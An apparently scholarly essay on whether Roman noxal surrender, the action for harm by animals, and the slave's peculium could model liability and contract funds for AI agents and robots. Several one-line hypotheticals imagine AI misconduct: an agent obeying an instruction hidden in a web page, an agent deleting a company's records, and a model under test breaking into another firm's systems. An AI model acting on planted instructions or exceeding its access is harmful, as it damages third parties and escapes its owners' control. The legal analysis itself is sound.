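# Noxal surrender in Roman law as a model for liability for AI agents

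## How Roman noxal liability worked

Noxal surrender (*noxae deditio*) was a remedy in Roman private law. When a slave, a child or a domestic animal did harm, the head of the household could either pay for it or hand the offender over to the victim. Lawyers call this noxal liability, from *noxa*, which meant both the harm and whoever did it. The remedy appears in the Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of around 450 BC, and still applied to slaves and animals when the emperor Justinian issued his codification in the 530s AD. A few legal scholars have asked whether the owner of a robot or an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks and makes transactions without step-by-step human control) could be liable on the same terms. More have looked to the *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and traded with but the master legally owned.

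A Roman slave could steal, break things and injure people, but he owned nothing and his victims could not sue him. He was not a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can hold rights, owe duties, own property and answer a lawsuit in its own name. Sons and daughters were free, but they too lived under the power (*potestas*) of the household head, normally the oldest living male ancestor, who owned whatever they acquired. *Actio de pauperie* (Klausberger, 2025) explains that noxal liability, in its developed form, put the risk of a slave's wrongs on his owner because the slave could act on his own but could not answer for his acts in court.

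Noxal liability arose from delicts, which were private wrongs for which the victim could sue, roughly like modern torts. *Grounds of Delictual Liability in Classical Roman Juridical Literature* (Mousourakis, 2022) lists four main delicts: theft, robbery, wrongful damage to property, and insult. Damages often punished as well as compensated. In the developed law, a thief caught in the act owed the victim four times the value of the goods, and other thieves owed twice the value. The owner of an offending slave was strictly liable, meaning that liability did not depend on proof that the owner was at fault.

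### From the wrong to the surrender

Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, describes noxal actions in the *Fourth Commentary* of his *Institutes*. Justinian's textbook of the same name covers them in *Book IV*. The *Digest*, Justinian's collection of extracts from earlier jurists, has the fullest set of cases. Scott (1932) translated its ninth book in *The Digest or Pandects*.

The Twelve Tables allowed noxal claims for theft by a slave. A later statute, the *lex Aquilia*, allowed them for damage to property, and the edict of the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil suits, added robbery and insult. The victim sued whoever owned the slave when the suit was brought. That owner had to have the slave in his power, which the jurist Ulpian took to mean that he was able to produce him; a runaway did not count, nor did a slave who had left the country. If the owner denied having the slave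 in his power, the victim could either require him to swear to it or pursue an action in which he could no longer surrender the slave.

An owner could leave Stichus undefended instead of contesting the claim, but he then had to transfer Stichus to the neighbour, just as if he had lost the case. If he did not, the praetor could let the neighbour lead Stichus away. An owner who contested the claim went through joinder of issue (*litis contestatio*), the formal step that fixed the claim and sent it to a judge. If the judge found against him, he could still choose between paying the award and surrendering Stichus.

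A neighbour who received Stichus became his owner. Brtko (2025), in *Noxae deditio delikventného otroka v prameňoch rímskeho práva*, shows this from several passages of the *Digest* and explains that ownership gave the neighbour the slave's labour, the opportunity for revenge, and legal as well as physical control. According to *Book IV*, the transfer was permanent, except that Stichus could apply to the praetor for his freedom, even against his new master's wishes, if he found enough money to compensate for the whole wrong. By Justinian's time, then, the victim's right over the slave had come to resemble security for a debt.

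If the slave Stichus had robbed several people, Ulpian held that he went to the first victim to obtain judgment, even if another had sued earlier. Victims who won later could not enforce their judgments. *Servus communis und Noxalhaftung* (Heßelschwerdt 2025) is a monograph on the further problems raised by slaves with more than one owner. The victim could sue any one of the joint owners for the full amount. Before joinder of issue, that owner could get out of the suit by giving up his share in the slave. Afterwards, he had to hand over the whole slave or pay the whole award, and then settle accounts with the other owners.

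### Why liability followed the offender

Gaius wrote that noxal actions follow the person of the culprit. Later lawyers quote the rule as *noxa caput sequitur*. D'Orazio (2025), in *Obligatio e responsabilità nelle azioni nossali*, translates this roughly as "the offence follows the head of the culprit", with the punishment going with it. If the owner sells Stichus after the theft, the neighbour sues the buyer. If the owner frees him, Stichus becomes personally liable and can no longer be surrendered. Conversely, when a free man committed a theft and later fell into slavery, his new master faced a noxal action for it.

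A claim lapsed if the victim became the slave's owner, because no obligation could exist between a master and his own slave. The two rival schools of Roman jurists disagreed about whether the claim revived if the victim later ceased to own the slave. One school thought that it did, because the claim had only been dormant. Gaius's school held that the claim had ended permanently, and Justinian adopted this view.

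The oldest explanation of the rule is that the wrong stuck to the offender's body for as long as he lived, so a change of owner or status made no difference. D'Orazio accepts this explanation and is not persuaded by the legal historian Boudewijn Sirks, who takes *caput* to mean the person holding power over the slave. Klausberger adds a practical reason that made sense to the jurists of the classical period (roughly the first century BC to the third century AD). A victim could claim against the present owner without having to find out who had owned the slave on the day of the theft. An outstanding noxal claim counted as a defect in the slave, so a buyer who had to meet one could seek redress from the seller.

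The offender's death usually ended the owner's liability. If the slave died before joinder of issue, the owner owed nothing, and Ulpian discharged even an owner who had taken up the defence without knowing that the slave was already dead. The outcome is less certain when the offender died during the trial. For animals, Klausberger infers that the trial went on and that the owner, with nothing left to surrender, owed the full award. A damaged passage of the *Fourth Commentary* seems to free an owner from liability if he handed over the offender's corpse.

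### The owner who knew

An owner could surrender a slave only if he had no part in the wrong. If a slave killed someone with his owner's knowledge, Ulpian treated the owner as the killer, so the owner owed full damages whatever the slave was worth. In Scott's translation of the *Digest*, Ulpian and his contemporary Paul both define knowledge narrowly, as being able to prevent the wrong and failing to do so. Paul imagines a master who watches from across a river while his slave injures someone against the master's will. Because the master could not have stopped the slave, he kept the right to surrender him. A man who saw another person's slave commit a wrong and later bought the slave also had this right, since he was not the owner at the time.

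An owner who knew of the wrong was liable for his own conduct, so he remained liable even if he sold or freed the slave, or the slave died. A joint owner who knew of the wrong owed the whole sum, while one who did not know could still surrender the slave.

The exception was apparently a later addition. Ulpian reports that the earlier jurist Celsus read the Twelve Tables as letting an owner surrender the slave even if the owner had known about the theft, whereas the *lex Aquilia* made the owner directly liable. Celsus thought that the *lex Aquilia* also excused the slave, who risked death if he disobeyed. Ulpian disagreed and sided with the jurist Julian, who held that the statute placed an extra burden on the owner but did not excuse the slave.

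### The smaller of two losses

For an owner without knowledge, the choice comes down to a comparison. Let D be the sum awarded to the victim and V the offender's value to the owner. An owner who cares only about money pays when D is below V and surrenders when it is above, so his loss is

L = min(D, V).

Suppose Stichus is worth 2,000 sesterces. If the award is 500, the owner pays it and keeps Stichus. If the award is 6,000, he hands Stichus over and loses 2,000. The victim then has a slave worth 2,000 instead of a judgment for 6,000, and bears the 4,000 difference. If the owner had known of the wrong and been able to stop it, he would have owed all 6,000.

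The share of that 4,000 that is real harm depends on the delict. If the 6,000 was the double penalty for stealing silver worth 3,000, a victim who never recovers the silver is out of pocket by 1,000 after receiving Stichus. If it was the plain cost of the damage, the whole 4,000 is uncompensated loss. Penal damages therefore partly protected theft victims from the effect of the liability cap (the most that an owner can lose, however large the harm). Klausberger, writing about animals, criticizes the arrangement because it does nothing for the owner of a valuable animal that causes slight damage, and leaves the victim badly short when a nearly worthless animal causes grave harm.

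The cap also applied to each claim separately. Gaius notes in the *Digest* that an owner who chose to pay for one wrong remained liable for any others. An owner who paid 1,500 for a first theft, then surrendered Stichus rather than pay 6,000 for a second, would lose 3,500 in all. Surrendering Stichus at the first claim would have limited the loss to his value of 2,000.

### Harm done by animals

The Twelve Tables gave a similar action for *pauperies*, harm done by a domestic animal. The owner was liable without fault but could surrender the animal. Ulpian defined *pauperies* as damage done without any wrong by the doer, since an animal has no reason and cannot commit a wrong. The original action covered four-footed animals, and Paul allowed an adapted form of it for others. As with slaves, the defendant was the current owner. A free person injured by an animal could recover medical costs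 and lost earnings but nothing for scars, because the law set no monetary value on a free person's body.

For the action to succeed, the animal had to have acted against its nature. This test is puzzling if taken literally, because Ulpian's examples include a horse that habitually kicked and an ox that habitually butted. Klausberger takes "nature" to mean the tameness of domestic animals. The owner bore the risk that an old wildness would break through, whether or not it had done so before. On this reading, the jurists were asking what caused the harm, and the action failed whenever the cause lay outside the animal.

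The cases in the *Digest* mostly fit. When a mule shed its load on a passer-by because the driver had overloaded it, the victim had to sue for wrongful damage instead. If a horse kicked out in pain, the person who had hurt it was liable, but the owner was liable if it kicked someone who was patting it. If one animal provoked another, the victim sued the owner of the one that began it. When two rams fought and one died, the dead ram's owner had a claim only if the other ram had started the fight. In another case, a groom was leading a horse into an inn's stable when the horse sniffed at a mule, which kicked out and broke the groom's leg. The jurist Alfenus held that the groom could sue the mule's owner.

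Wild animals fell outside the action. Ulpian gives the example of an escaped bear, whose keeper ceased to own it when it got away, so there was no owner to sue. Some modern scholars conclude that the action applied while the bear was still caged. Klausberger thinks Ulpian's wording excludes wild beasts altogether, since a bear that mauls someone is acting according to its nature. Either way, the owners of the most dangerous animals avoided this form of liability, and a separate edict partly filled the gap. It forbade keeping dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road, let the judge set a fair sum when a free person was injured, and imposed double damages for other harm.

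### Vengeance or a limit on loss

Gaius justified surrender as fair to the owner. He wrote that it would be unjust for a father or master to lose more than the offender's own body through the misconduct of a son or slave. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this as a historical explanation in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of *The Common Law* (1881). He wrote that treating surrender as a limit on an otherwise unlimited liability "puts the cart before the horse". In his account, the victim originally had a claim to the offender's body, for vengeance, and payment came later as a way for the owner to buy off that vengeance.

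Holmes's best evidence is the rule that liability followed the offender. If the action had rested on the owner's responsibility, he argued, the victim would have sued whoever controlled the slave at the time of the wrong. He also pointed to the escaped bear, and to Celsus's report that under the Twelve Tables even an owner who knew of the wrong had only to surrender the slave. Greek law had similar rules. Plutarch records a law of Solon that required the owner of a dog that had bitten someone to hand it over, and in Plato's *Laws* an owner who failed to surrender an offending slave had to make good the loss. Plato's rule is close enough to the Roman one to cast some doubt on the claim, in the publisher's summary of Heßelschwerdt's book, that noxal liability was a peculiar invention of the Romans.

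D'Orazio proposes a third account, in which surrender served from the beginning to limit revenge. It confined the victim's vengeance to the culprit and so protected the rest of the family group, including its head. D'Orazio doubts that the early rule existed to save owners money. Slaves were then rare and valuable, so the option to pay, rather than surrender, helped a master by letting him keep the slave. A free son had no market price, so a rule about financial exposure fits him poorly. D'Orazio offers all this as conjecture and expects the origin of noxal liability to remain largely a mystery.

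The evidence for the earliest period is thin, since the Twelve Tables survive only in later quotations, but it favours Holmes on the order of events. In Ulpian's report of the provision on animals, surrender comes first and payment second. Klausberger accepts that order and adds that the purpose of surrender changed. At first it gave the victim access to an offender who would otherwise have gone unpunished. By Gaius's time the jurists saw it as a privilege of the innocent owner, which was correct for the law of their own day even if they were wrong about its origins. Holmes thought lawyers commonly found a new reason for a rule after the original one had disappeared. He mentions an American statute of 1851 that let shipowners end their liability for many losses at sea by surrendering the ship and its pending freight. Its drafters defended it on the ground that a merchant should risk only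 what he had put into the venture.

### The end of surrender for children

Fathers could once surrender sons and daughters on the same principle as slaves. In Gaius's day, the two schools of jurists still disagreed over whether transferring a son required three ceremonial sales or only one. By the sixth century the practice had died out, and Justinian's *Book IV* condemns it as inhuman. A father who gave up a son might suffer more than the son did, and decency ruled out giving up a daughter. Victims could still sue a son in person for his own delicts. Justinian kept noxal surrender for slaves, whom no one could sue.

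## Handing over the robot or the software

Very few writers have applied noxal surrender itself to machines. The technology lawyer Andrew Katz mentions it in a footnote to *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. The article is about contracts, and Katz sets aside liability for wrongs as a separate subject. In the footnote, he observes that Roman owners and victims generally agreed on a payment instead of surrender, so the rule worked as a form of limited liability. He calls it a blunt instrument because a slave's value had nothing to do with the size of the harm. The footnote also includes a one-sentence speculation that a person harmed by a robot might have the right to take ownership of it.

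### Mulligan's argument from satisfaction

In *Revenge against Robots*, the American law professor Mulligan (2018) makes a much fuller case, beginning with a road accident. Suppose that a generous public fund pays an injured pedestrian at once, and the driver goes home. The pedestrian is no worse off financially but may still be frustrated, because the driver has no further involvement. The pedestrian lacks what Mulligan calls satisfaction, which means restoring the balance of standing and power between victim and wrongdoer. An apology, a court's finding or a token award of damages can provide it, and so can revenge.

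Mulligan next argues that a robot can be the right target, using the example of a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day starts breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. Other robots of the same kind don't do this, and the programmers cannot explain it. Their work was necessary for the damage to happen, but so were thousands of other things, and the robot's own experiences came between their work and the damage. Mulligan concludes that the robot was the proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. The law can still make a manufacturer or insurer pay, but Mulligan argues that victims cannot simply decide to draw satisfaction from someone who does not appear to have caused their suffering.

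This argument does not require the robot to deserve blame. Mulligan thinks a robot is either as blameworthy as a human or more like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve anything. Either way, its moral status gives no reason to spare it if punishing it would help the victim.

Mulligan therefore suggests that noxal surrender might be the most satisfying outcome. The victim would receive the robot with the law's backing, and could use it or smash it with a baseball bat. Mulligan relies on a history of English law and calls surrender an "early Middle Age practice", but the Roman rule is about a thousand years older.

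Mulligan's version also differs from the Roman one, in which the owner chose between surrender and payment. Mulligan treats compensation and satisfaction as separate questions, so a victim could in principle receive both the money and the robot, whatever the owner preferred. This is closer to the vengeance that Holmes saw at the origin of noxal liability than to the limit on the owner's loss that Gaius defended. Katz, by contrast, has that limit in mind.

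### Innocent owners and milder remedies

One objection is that taking the robot punishes an owner who has done nothing wrong. Mulligan compares this with civil asset forfeiture, which lets American authorities seize property used in a crime even if its owner is innocent. Critics have attacked forfeiture for the same reason. Mulligan answers that it usually concerns money, cars and other goods, which are only tools, whereas an autonomous robot acts on its own. The law already allows the authorities to put down a dangerous dog over its owner's objections. The risk of losing a robot would also encourage an owner to train and control it carefully, and might create a market for insurance.

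This answer is only partly convincing. It explains why someone might single out the robot, but the loss still falls on the owner. The comparison with dogs is also weaker than it looks. The Californian statute that Mulligan cites lets the authorities destroy a vicious dog if releasing it would seriously threaten the public. It aims to prevent further attacks, whereas a victim who takes over a dangerous robot and keeps using it does not prevent further harm.

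Mulligan accepts that surrender would sometimes be disproportionate, for instance if the robot was unique, hard to replace or very expensive compared with the harm. A court could then order someone to examine the robot's code for a way to prevent a repetition. The remedy might be to add to the program, or to erase some or all of the robot's memory so that it had to learn again.

Another option is to let the owner keep the robot and pay what it is worth. Mulligan takes this from the English law of deodands, under which an object or animal that had caused a person's death was forfeit to the Crown. A coroner's jury decided whether the thing had caused the death and usually set a price on it. The owner usually kept the thing and paid that price as a fine. Mulligan suspects that such a payment would satisfy victims less than the robot itself. It would also be a poor way to set compensation, because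 the amount depends on the value of the object, not on the size of the loss.

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, reply to Mulligan. They agree that punishing a robot may help the victim psychologically, but they call it "socially wasteful" and compare it to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why. They support what they call a robot death penalty, meaning permanent shutdown, for a robot that keeps causing unjustified harm and that no one can correct. They think even this should be rare, because a self-learning machine's useful and harmful habits may be hard to separate. Shutdown protects everyone from the machine, whereas surrender gives it to one person, who is free to switch it back on.

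### Slaves or animals as the model

Roman law had separate rules for slaves and animals, and they do not fit AI equally well. A victim who sued over a slave had to show that the slave had committed a delict. Theft required dishonest intent, and wrongful damage required at least carelessness. Applying the rule for slaves to AI would mean finding software at fault.

A court might establish carelessness by comparing the software with a standard instead of looking for a guilty mind. Lemley and Casey suggest judging a robot by how safe it is compared with others of its type. Soydan Katruff (2023) reports a similar proposal for an "average robot" standard in *Roma Hukukunda Kölelik Kavramıyla Günümüzdeki Yapay Zekâ Kavramının Haksız Fiil Hukuku Bakımından Karşılaştırılması*, a Turkish doctoral thesis that compares Roman slaves with AI in tort law. Such a comparison would not establish theft or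 a deliberate insult, because those wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer intended.

The action for *pauperies* avoids this difficulty because it covered harm by a creature that could not commit a wrong, so it is the better Roman starting point for AI. Soydan Katruff finds the comparison with animals rather forced because, although robots and animals are both unpredictable and hard to control, an animal's lack of awareness is too unlike the workings of a sophisticated program. That objection seems stronger against a general likeness between robots and animals than against borrowing this rule, which requires only that the thing doing the harm be incapable of fault.

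The test of causation is a more serious obstacle. The Roman action failed if the cause of the harm lay outside the animal, and an AI agent almost always acts in response to something outside it. If a stranger hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, the owner could argue that the stranger provoked the agent, as someone might provoke a horse, and the victim would then have to find the stranger. Even Mulligan's gardening robot may have gone wrong because of unusual inputs. A court would have to decide whether behaviour learned from past inputs had become part of the robot's own nature, and the Roman cases about mules and rams give little help in deciding this.

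South African courts still hear the *actio de pauperie*, the Roman action for damage done by animals. Meyer (2024), in *Civil Liability for Delicts Caused by Emerging Digital Technology*, considers it as a guide for AI after finding other parts of South African law unsuitable. Meyer reads the country's consumer protection statute as covering only tangible goods, which leaves out software, and employers' liability for employees covers only humans. Under the *actio de pauperie*, the victim must show that the defendant owned the animal when it did the damage, whereas in Rome the victim sued whoever owned it at the time of the lawsuit. The victim must also show that the animal was domesticated and acted contrary to its nature, and that the victim was lawfully present. The owner has a defence if the animal was reacting to an outside stimulus or if someone provoked it.

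In the formulation that Meyer quotes, the owner must compensate for the damage and cannot hand over the animal instead. It therefore offers a model of strict liability without the Roman cap. Meyer thinks it could provide some guidance but judges it inadequate. One objection is that an owner should not escape liability by showing that the technology behaved abnormally. This is puzzling, because the victim has to prove abnormal behaviour. Meyer's better objection is that manufacturers, users and others may all alter a system after its sale, so its owner may have had little to do with the change that caused the harm. Meyer recommends that South Africa adapt the European Union's approach as it stood in 2024, which concentrates on manufacturers and operators.

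Revolidis and Dahi (2018), in *The Peculiar Case of the Mushroom Picking Robot*, doubt that robots need a liability law of their own. They argue that other areas of law have already dealt successfully with the difficulties robots present, and that robots are too varied for one uniform rule. They would adapt the ways civil liability already distributes risk, though they leave the details open. If they are right, a legislature could borrow strict liability from the law on animals and leave surrender out. Anyone who wanted to revive surrender would have to show that it adds something useful for the victim or the owner.

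### Three cases

Suppose a delivery robot worth $20,000 hits a parked car and does $5,000 of damage. A Roman owner would pay the $5,000 and keep the robot. The victim would recover the whole loss but could not take revenge on the robot. If a court ordered surrender as Mulligan proposes, the owner would lose $20,000 over a $5,000 accident, or $25,000 if he also had to pay for the repairs. Mulligan's exception for robots that are expensive compared with the harm would probably apply, and the court would order a change to the program instead. A payment modelled on the deodand would come to $20,000, four times the damage.

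Suppose that the same robot starts a fire that does $500,000 of damage. A Roman owner would hand it over, and the victim would receive something worth at most 4% of the loss and bear at least $480,000. Soydan Katruff reports that other writers have noticed that liability modelled on noxal liability would be capped at the value of the AI system. The robot would probably fetch less than $20,000, because buyers would know about the fire and it might not run without the manufacturer's software. Noxal liability followed the offender, so a victim who put the robot to work would also be liable for any later fire it caused.

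The third case is a software agent that wrongly deletes a company's records, causing a loss of $500,000. The agent's owner can make another copy at almost no cost. Katz remarks in a different footnote that software agents can reproduce, but he does not connect this with surrender. Copying damages the whole idea of surrender, because an owner who hands over a copy of a program can keep using it, unlike a Roman owner, who lost Stichus by surrendering him.

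What the owner loses, and what the victim gains, depends on what changes hands:

- **A copy of the agent.** The owner loses almost nothing, so the Roman cap falls to almost nothing too. The victim gets a program that may be available to anyone for a monthly fee, and bears nearly the whole $500,000.
- **The model's weights.** These are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. A developer that had to hand them over and delete every other copy might lose a product worth billions, so it would pay the $500,000 instead. Even a duplicate of secret weights could be costly to give away, since the victim might sell it to a competitor or run it without safeguards. If the developer has already published the weights, they are worthless as compensation.
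- **The account.** This may contain the agent's instructions, its stored memory and its access to other services. It comes closest to the individual agent that did the harm, but it may have no resale value and may hold other people's private data.
- **The hardware.** This is often a rented server that belongs to a third company. Once someone has wiped it, nothing of the agent remains.

It may also be unclear who could surrender the agent. When a business runs an agent on a developer's model, it typically owns its instructions and data but has only a licence to use the model. The developer owns the model but did not choose the task. A Roman defendant had to own the slave and have him in his power, but here ownership and power are split between different companies. The Roman rules on joint owners do not solve this, because a joint owner who lost at trial had to hand over the whole slave or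 pay the whole award, and the business cannot hand over a model it does not own. If it surrendered its account, the victim might receive only a licence that the developer could cancel.

Lemley and Casey find the same problem with shutting robots down. They see no sense in switching off the robot that did the harm while others keep running the same code, unless the cause was a manufacturing defect in that one machine. To them, shutdown means destroying the code. Some fleets share what each robot learns, so the whole fleet would have to be shut down unless someone could isolate the faulty input. But many of those robots may belong to people who were not part of the lawsuit, and courts generally cannot take their property without a fair process.

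A flaw shared by many copies may also harm thousands of people. In Rome, the first victim to obtain judgment got the slave and the others could not enforce their judgments, which would be a strange way to deal with a fault in a widely used model. Mulligan's case for taking revenge on the machine gives little support for surrender here. It is strongest for a single robot that has gone wrong in its own way, and Mulligan accepts that when many devices make the same error, people may reasonably blame the developer or manufacturer.

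Ownership would be clearer if a developer were testing its own model and the model broke into another company's systems. The developer could surrender the model, but handing over a copy would not repair the harm from the intrusion, and the developer would still have its own copy.

### Would surrender satisfy anyone?

Mulligan's proposal depends on a psychological claim for which the evidence is mixed. Mulligan cites an experiment in which revenge satisfied people when its target both suffered and recognised why. A robot may be unable to show this recognition in a way that people appreciate, so Mulligan wants a court or another public authority to provide it. Mulligan also cites research finding that revenge can make people dwell on the wrong for longer. Victims who took an active part in their court cases and told their stories tended to feel better about the outcome, even though they were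 less likely to receive as much money. These findings support a public hearing for victims more strongly than they support handing over the robot.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on whether people want to punish AI. In the most relevant studies, by Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2020 and 2021), participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. Yet most were unwilling to grant AI either assets or independence, which the researchers considered necessary for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or stop the AI from repeating its mistakes, and thought its only likely use was to reform the system. This favours Mulligan's milder remedy of correcting the program.

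People may act differently in the heat of the moment, when the wish to hit back at a machine can be strong enough that they will pay to do it. In a 2004 experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, participants who discovered that a computer program had divided a shared fund unfairly gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less. They later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues point out that an unfair split of money is a much smaller matter than the military and medical harms in Lima's studies, so the results are hard to compare.

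None of the experiments in the review offered victims ownership of the machine, so they provide only indirect evidence about surrender. The evidence is even weaker for software. Ungless and colleagues suspect that destroying a self-driving car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program, but they want experiments to test this. They cite a study in which people hesitated to switch off a social robot only when it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. They also find it unclear how Mulligan's remedies would apply to AI without a body, or what would count as the accused when a system is spread across many machines or exists in several versions.

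## The peculium as a model for an AI agent's contracts

Noxal liability covered only delicts, or private wrongs. If a slave bought a neighbour's silver on credit and never paid, he had committed no delict, so the neighbour could not bring a noxal action. Roman law dealt with such debts separately, often through the *peculium*, the fund that a slave managed for his master. Writers who adapt the peculium to AI therefore focus mainly on contracts, and on who pays when an AI agent's purchase or sale goes wrong.

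The problem became pressing as Rome expanded across the Mediterranean from about the second century BC. Households acquired many more slaves, and masters put some in charge of businesses. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that under the older civil law a contract bound only the people who made it. A master could keep what his slave gained from a bargain and owe nothing, and the other party could not sue the slave. Suppliers and customers were therefore reluctant to deal with slaves. The praetors gradually responded with six actions against the master, known as the *actiones adiecticiae qualitatis* because they added his liability to the slave's.

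### The fund and the six actions

A peculium could contain any kind of property, including other slaves, who might have peculia of their own. Slaves commonly used money from the peculium to buy their freedom. A master who granted free administration of the peculium gave the slave general authority to do business with it, and did not have to supervise each deal.

Heine and Quintavalla divide the six actions by the extent of the master's liability. It had no cap in the first three, where he had authorised the dealing, but was capped in the other three.

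| Action | When a creditor could use it | What the master owed |
|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* | The master had ordered the particular deal, or approved it afterwards | The whole debt |
| *Institoria* | The master had put the slave in charge of a business, such as a shop | The whole debt, if the deal fell within the appointment |
| *Exercitoria* | The operator of a ship had made the slave its captain | The whole debt, if the deal fell within the appointment |
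| *De peculio* | The slave had a fund | Up to the value of the fund, less what the slave owed the master |
| *De in rem verso* | The master had gained from the deal | Up to the amount of the gain |
| *Tributoria* | The master knew that the slave was trading with the fund | A proportionate share of the trading stock |

Under the *actio quod iussu*, the master had to give his order fairly formally, whether before witnesses, by letter, on oath or through a messenger. An appointment covered a whole line of business. The action against ship operators mattered most to people in distant ports, who might sell equipment to a captain hundreds of miles from his master.

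The *actio de peculio* reached further than the others in covering deals that the master had never authorised, and even those he had forbidden. The *actio de in rem verso* also applied to deals he did not know about. Katz notes that reasonable food and clothing for the slave counted as a gain to the master, since the slave was his property. Some scholars doubt whether the *actio tributoria* belongs in the group, but it addressed a weakness in the *actio de peculio*, as an example shows.

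Suppose Stichus trades in pottery with a fund of 10,000 sesterces. He owes his master 4,000 and an outside supplier 9,000. No court would enforce a slave's debt to his master, but the jurists counted such debts when they valued the fund. If the master had appointed Stichus to run the business, the supplier could recover all 9,000. If the master had given no authorisation, the supplier would probably begin with the *actio de peculio*. The master deducts his 4,000 first, so the supplier gets 6,000 and loses 3,000. If the deal had enriched the master by 2,000, perhaps because Stichus used some of the goods to repair the master's house, the *actio de in rem verso* adds that amount and the supplier gets 8,000.

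Suppose instead that the master gained nothing from the deal but knew about the trading, and that the whole fund is trading stock. Under the *actio tributoria* he loses his priority. The debts come to 13,000 and the fund to 10,000, so each creditor receives about 77% of what he is owed. The supplier gets about 6,923 and the master about 3,077.

If F is the fund, M the master's claim and D the supplier's, the *actio de peculio* pays the supplier F − M, up to D, and the *actio tributoria* pays F × D/(D + M). The second amount is larger whenever the fund cannot pay both claims in full (D + M > F). The gap widens as the master's claim grows. If Stichus owed his master 10,000 instead of 4,000, the supplier would get nothing under the first action and about 4,737 under the second.

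### Could a creditor rely on the fund?

Katz raises two practical difficulties in a footnote and leaves them for further research. People who dealt with a slave may not have known how much was in his fund or how many others already had claims on it. The fund also belonged to the master, and the court valued it at the time of judgment, so he might have taken it back before a creditor obtained judgment.

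Roman law had only a partial answer to the first difficulty. A master could put up a notice forbidding people to deal with the slave who ran his shop, or setting conditions. Ulpian required the notice to be written in plain letters, in Greek or Latin depending on the place, and posted conspicuously in front of the shop. If rain or age destroyed it, the master was liable as if he had never posted it. Customers could learn from the notice what the slave had authority to do, but not what was in the fund.

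The law gave creditors more protection against a master who drained the fund. The *actio tributoria* stopped a master who knew about the trading from putting his own claims first, though it applied only to the trading stock. Ulpian also reports that the praetor counted anything the master had removed in bad faith as part of the fund. A creditor could therefore recover money taken out to cheat him, but he had to show the bad faith, and an honest withdrawal still reduced what he could recover.

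### Katz's register

Katz's own proposal is a public register, which would meet both difficulties. He starts with a trading agent that begins to overpay wildly because of a programming error. The sellers demand the inflated price from its owner, who replies that they should have realised something was wrong. On a closed exchange, the members can settle such questions in advance by signing a common agreement. But a closed exchange keeps people out, and Katz points out that the number of possible trades rises roughly with the square of the number of traders. Ten traders can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

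Katz's register would let agents trade in an open market. Owners could choose to join, and those who did would receive limited liability in return for setting aside a fund. Those who did not would bear whatever liability the law normally imposed, which Katz expects to be strict liability for everything the agent did. The register would confirm the agent's identity, using existing systems of digital certificates, and show who owned it, how large its fund was and what claims might still fall on it. Katz compares this to the information that the British vehicle authority holds about a car, its insurer and its roadworthiness test.

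A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund. At first it would probably demand a deposit of the full amount. Once it had seen how risky the agent was, it could accept a smaller deposit and charge an annual fee for covering the rest. Katz would not extend limited liability to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

The outstanding claims are the hardest part to keep up to date. Each deal would include an agreed maximum exposure, which the register would count against the fund. If an agent had a fund of $10,000 and existing exposures of $7,000, a new supplier would see that only $3,000 was free and could turn down a $9,000 order. The register would release each exposure when both sides of the deal reported that they were satisfied or when the time limit for claims ran out. An agent that made thousands of deals an hour would need thousands of entries. Two suppliers who checked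 at the same moment might also rely on the same $3,000 unless the register reserved it for one of them.

A registered fund guaranteed by an outside institution would protect suppliers better than the Roman peculium did, because a supplier could check the free balance before agreeing to a contract and the owner could not secretly empty the fund. The rules would still have to bar the owner from claiming against the fund as a creditor. Otherwise the owner could deduct their own claims first, as a Roman master could. Copying makes surrender nearly pointless for software, but it is less of a problem here because the creditor receives money instead of the program. If several copies of an agent used the same identity, though, the register would have to add their exposures together.

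The register limits how much the overpaying agent's owner can lose, but a court must still decide whether the inflated contracts are binding. If they are, sellers who knowingly exploited the error could use up the fund before honest suppliers are paid.

### Pagallo's digital peculium

Pagallo (2011), in *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, applies Katz's idea to robots generally. The title refers to three ways of thinking about a robot. Pagallo rejects the first, the robot as a criminal, because robots lack the intentions that criminal law requires. The second treats a robot as a household appliance, which seems inadequate for a machine that learns from its surroundings and can surprise its designers. The third treats it as a slave, whom Roman law classed as a thing even though he could make decisions that affected his master's rights.

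Pagallo favors the peculium because such a fund would save owners from ruin and give other people something to claim against. Unlimited liability for everything their robots did might deter many owners from using them, and it would put the burden on owners instead of on the companies that designed and made the machines. Pagallo thinks a fund would work whether or not the law made robots legal persons. Robots would also avoid some of the difficulty that Katz has with anonymous software, since people would often deal with them face to face.

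Pagallo goes too far in describing the fund as a guarantee that slaves' obligations would be met. In the pottery example, the supplier lost 3,000 under the *actio de peculio* even though the fund was larger than his claim. A fund guarantees payment only up to the balance left for outside creditors, which is why Katz wants the register to show that balance.

This kind of fund is now usually called a digital peculium. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, considers it as an alternative to making robots legal persons, which Izumo thought premature for the robots of the time. Some scholars and industrialists had linked legal personhood to proposals that robots own property and pay tax. The Roman peculium suits as an alternative because the slave used the fund without owning it.

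A digital peculium is useful only for a machine that makes contracts. A digital assistant that only compares flights needs no fund, but one that books them might. In its strongest form, the digital peculium would make the robot alone liable and release its designer, manufacturer, operator and user. A creditor would not have to work out who had given the robot its powers, or whether it had exceeded them. But if the user had typed the wrong price limit, the fund would cover the loss as far as it could, and creditors would bear the rest. The Roman model offers little support for this version, since the defendant in all six actions was the master.

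Pagallo treats torts separately, starting from the *lex Aquilia*, and expects modern law to add a new form of liability without fault for what robots do. One possibility is to limit the owner's liability to the value of the robot's fund plus any compulsory insurance. Other possibilities follow existing rules for children and animals. In some legal systems, parents can escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented the child's act, and an animal's owner can do so by proving that the harm happened by chance. Pagallo expects the right rule to vary with the type of robot.

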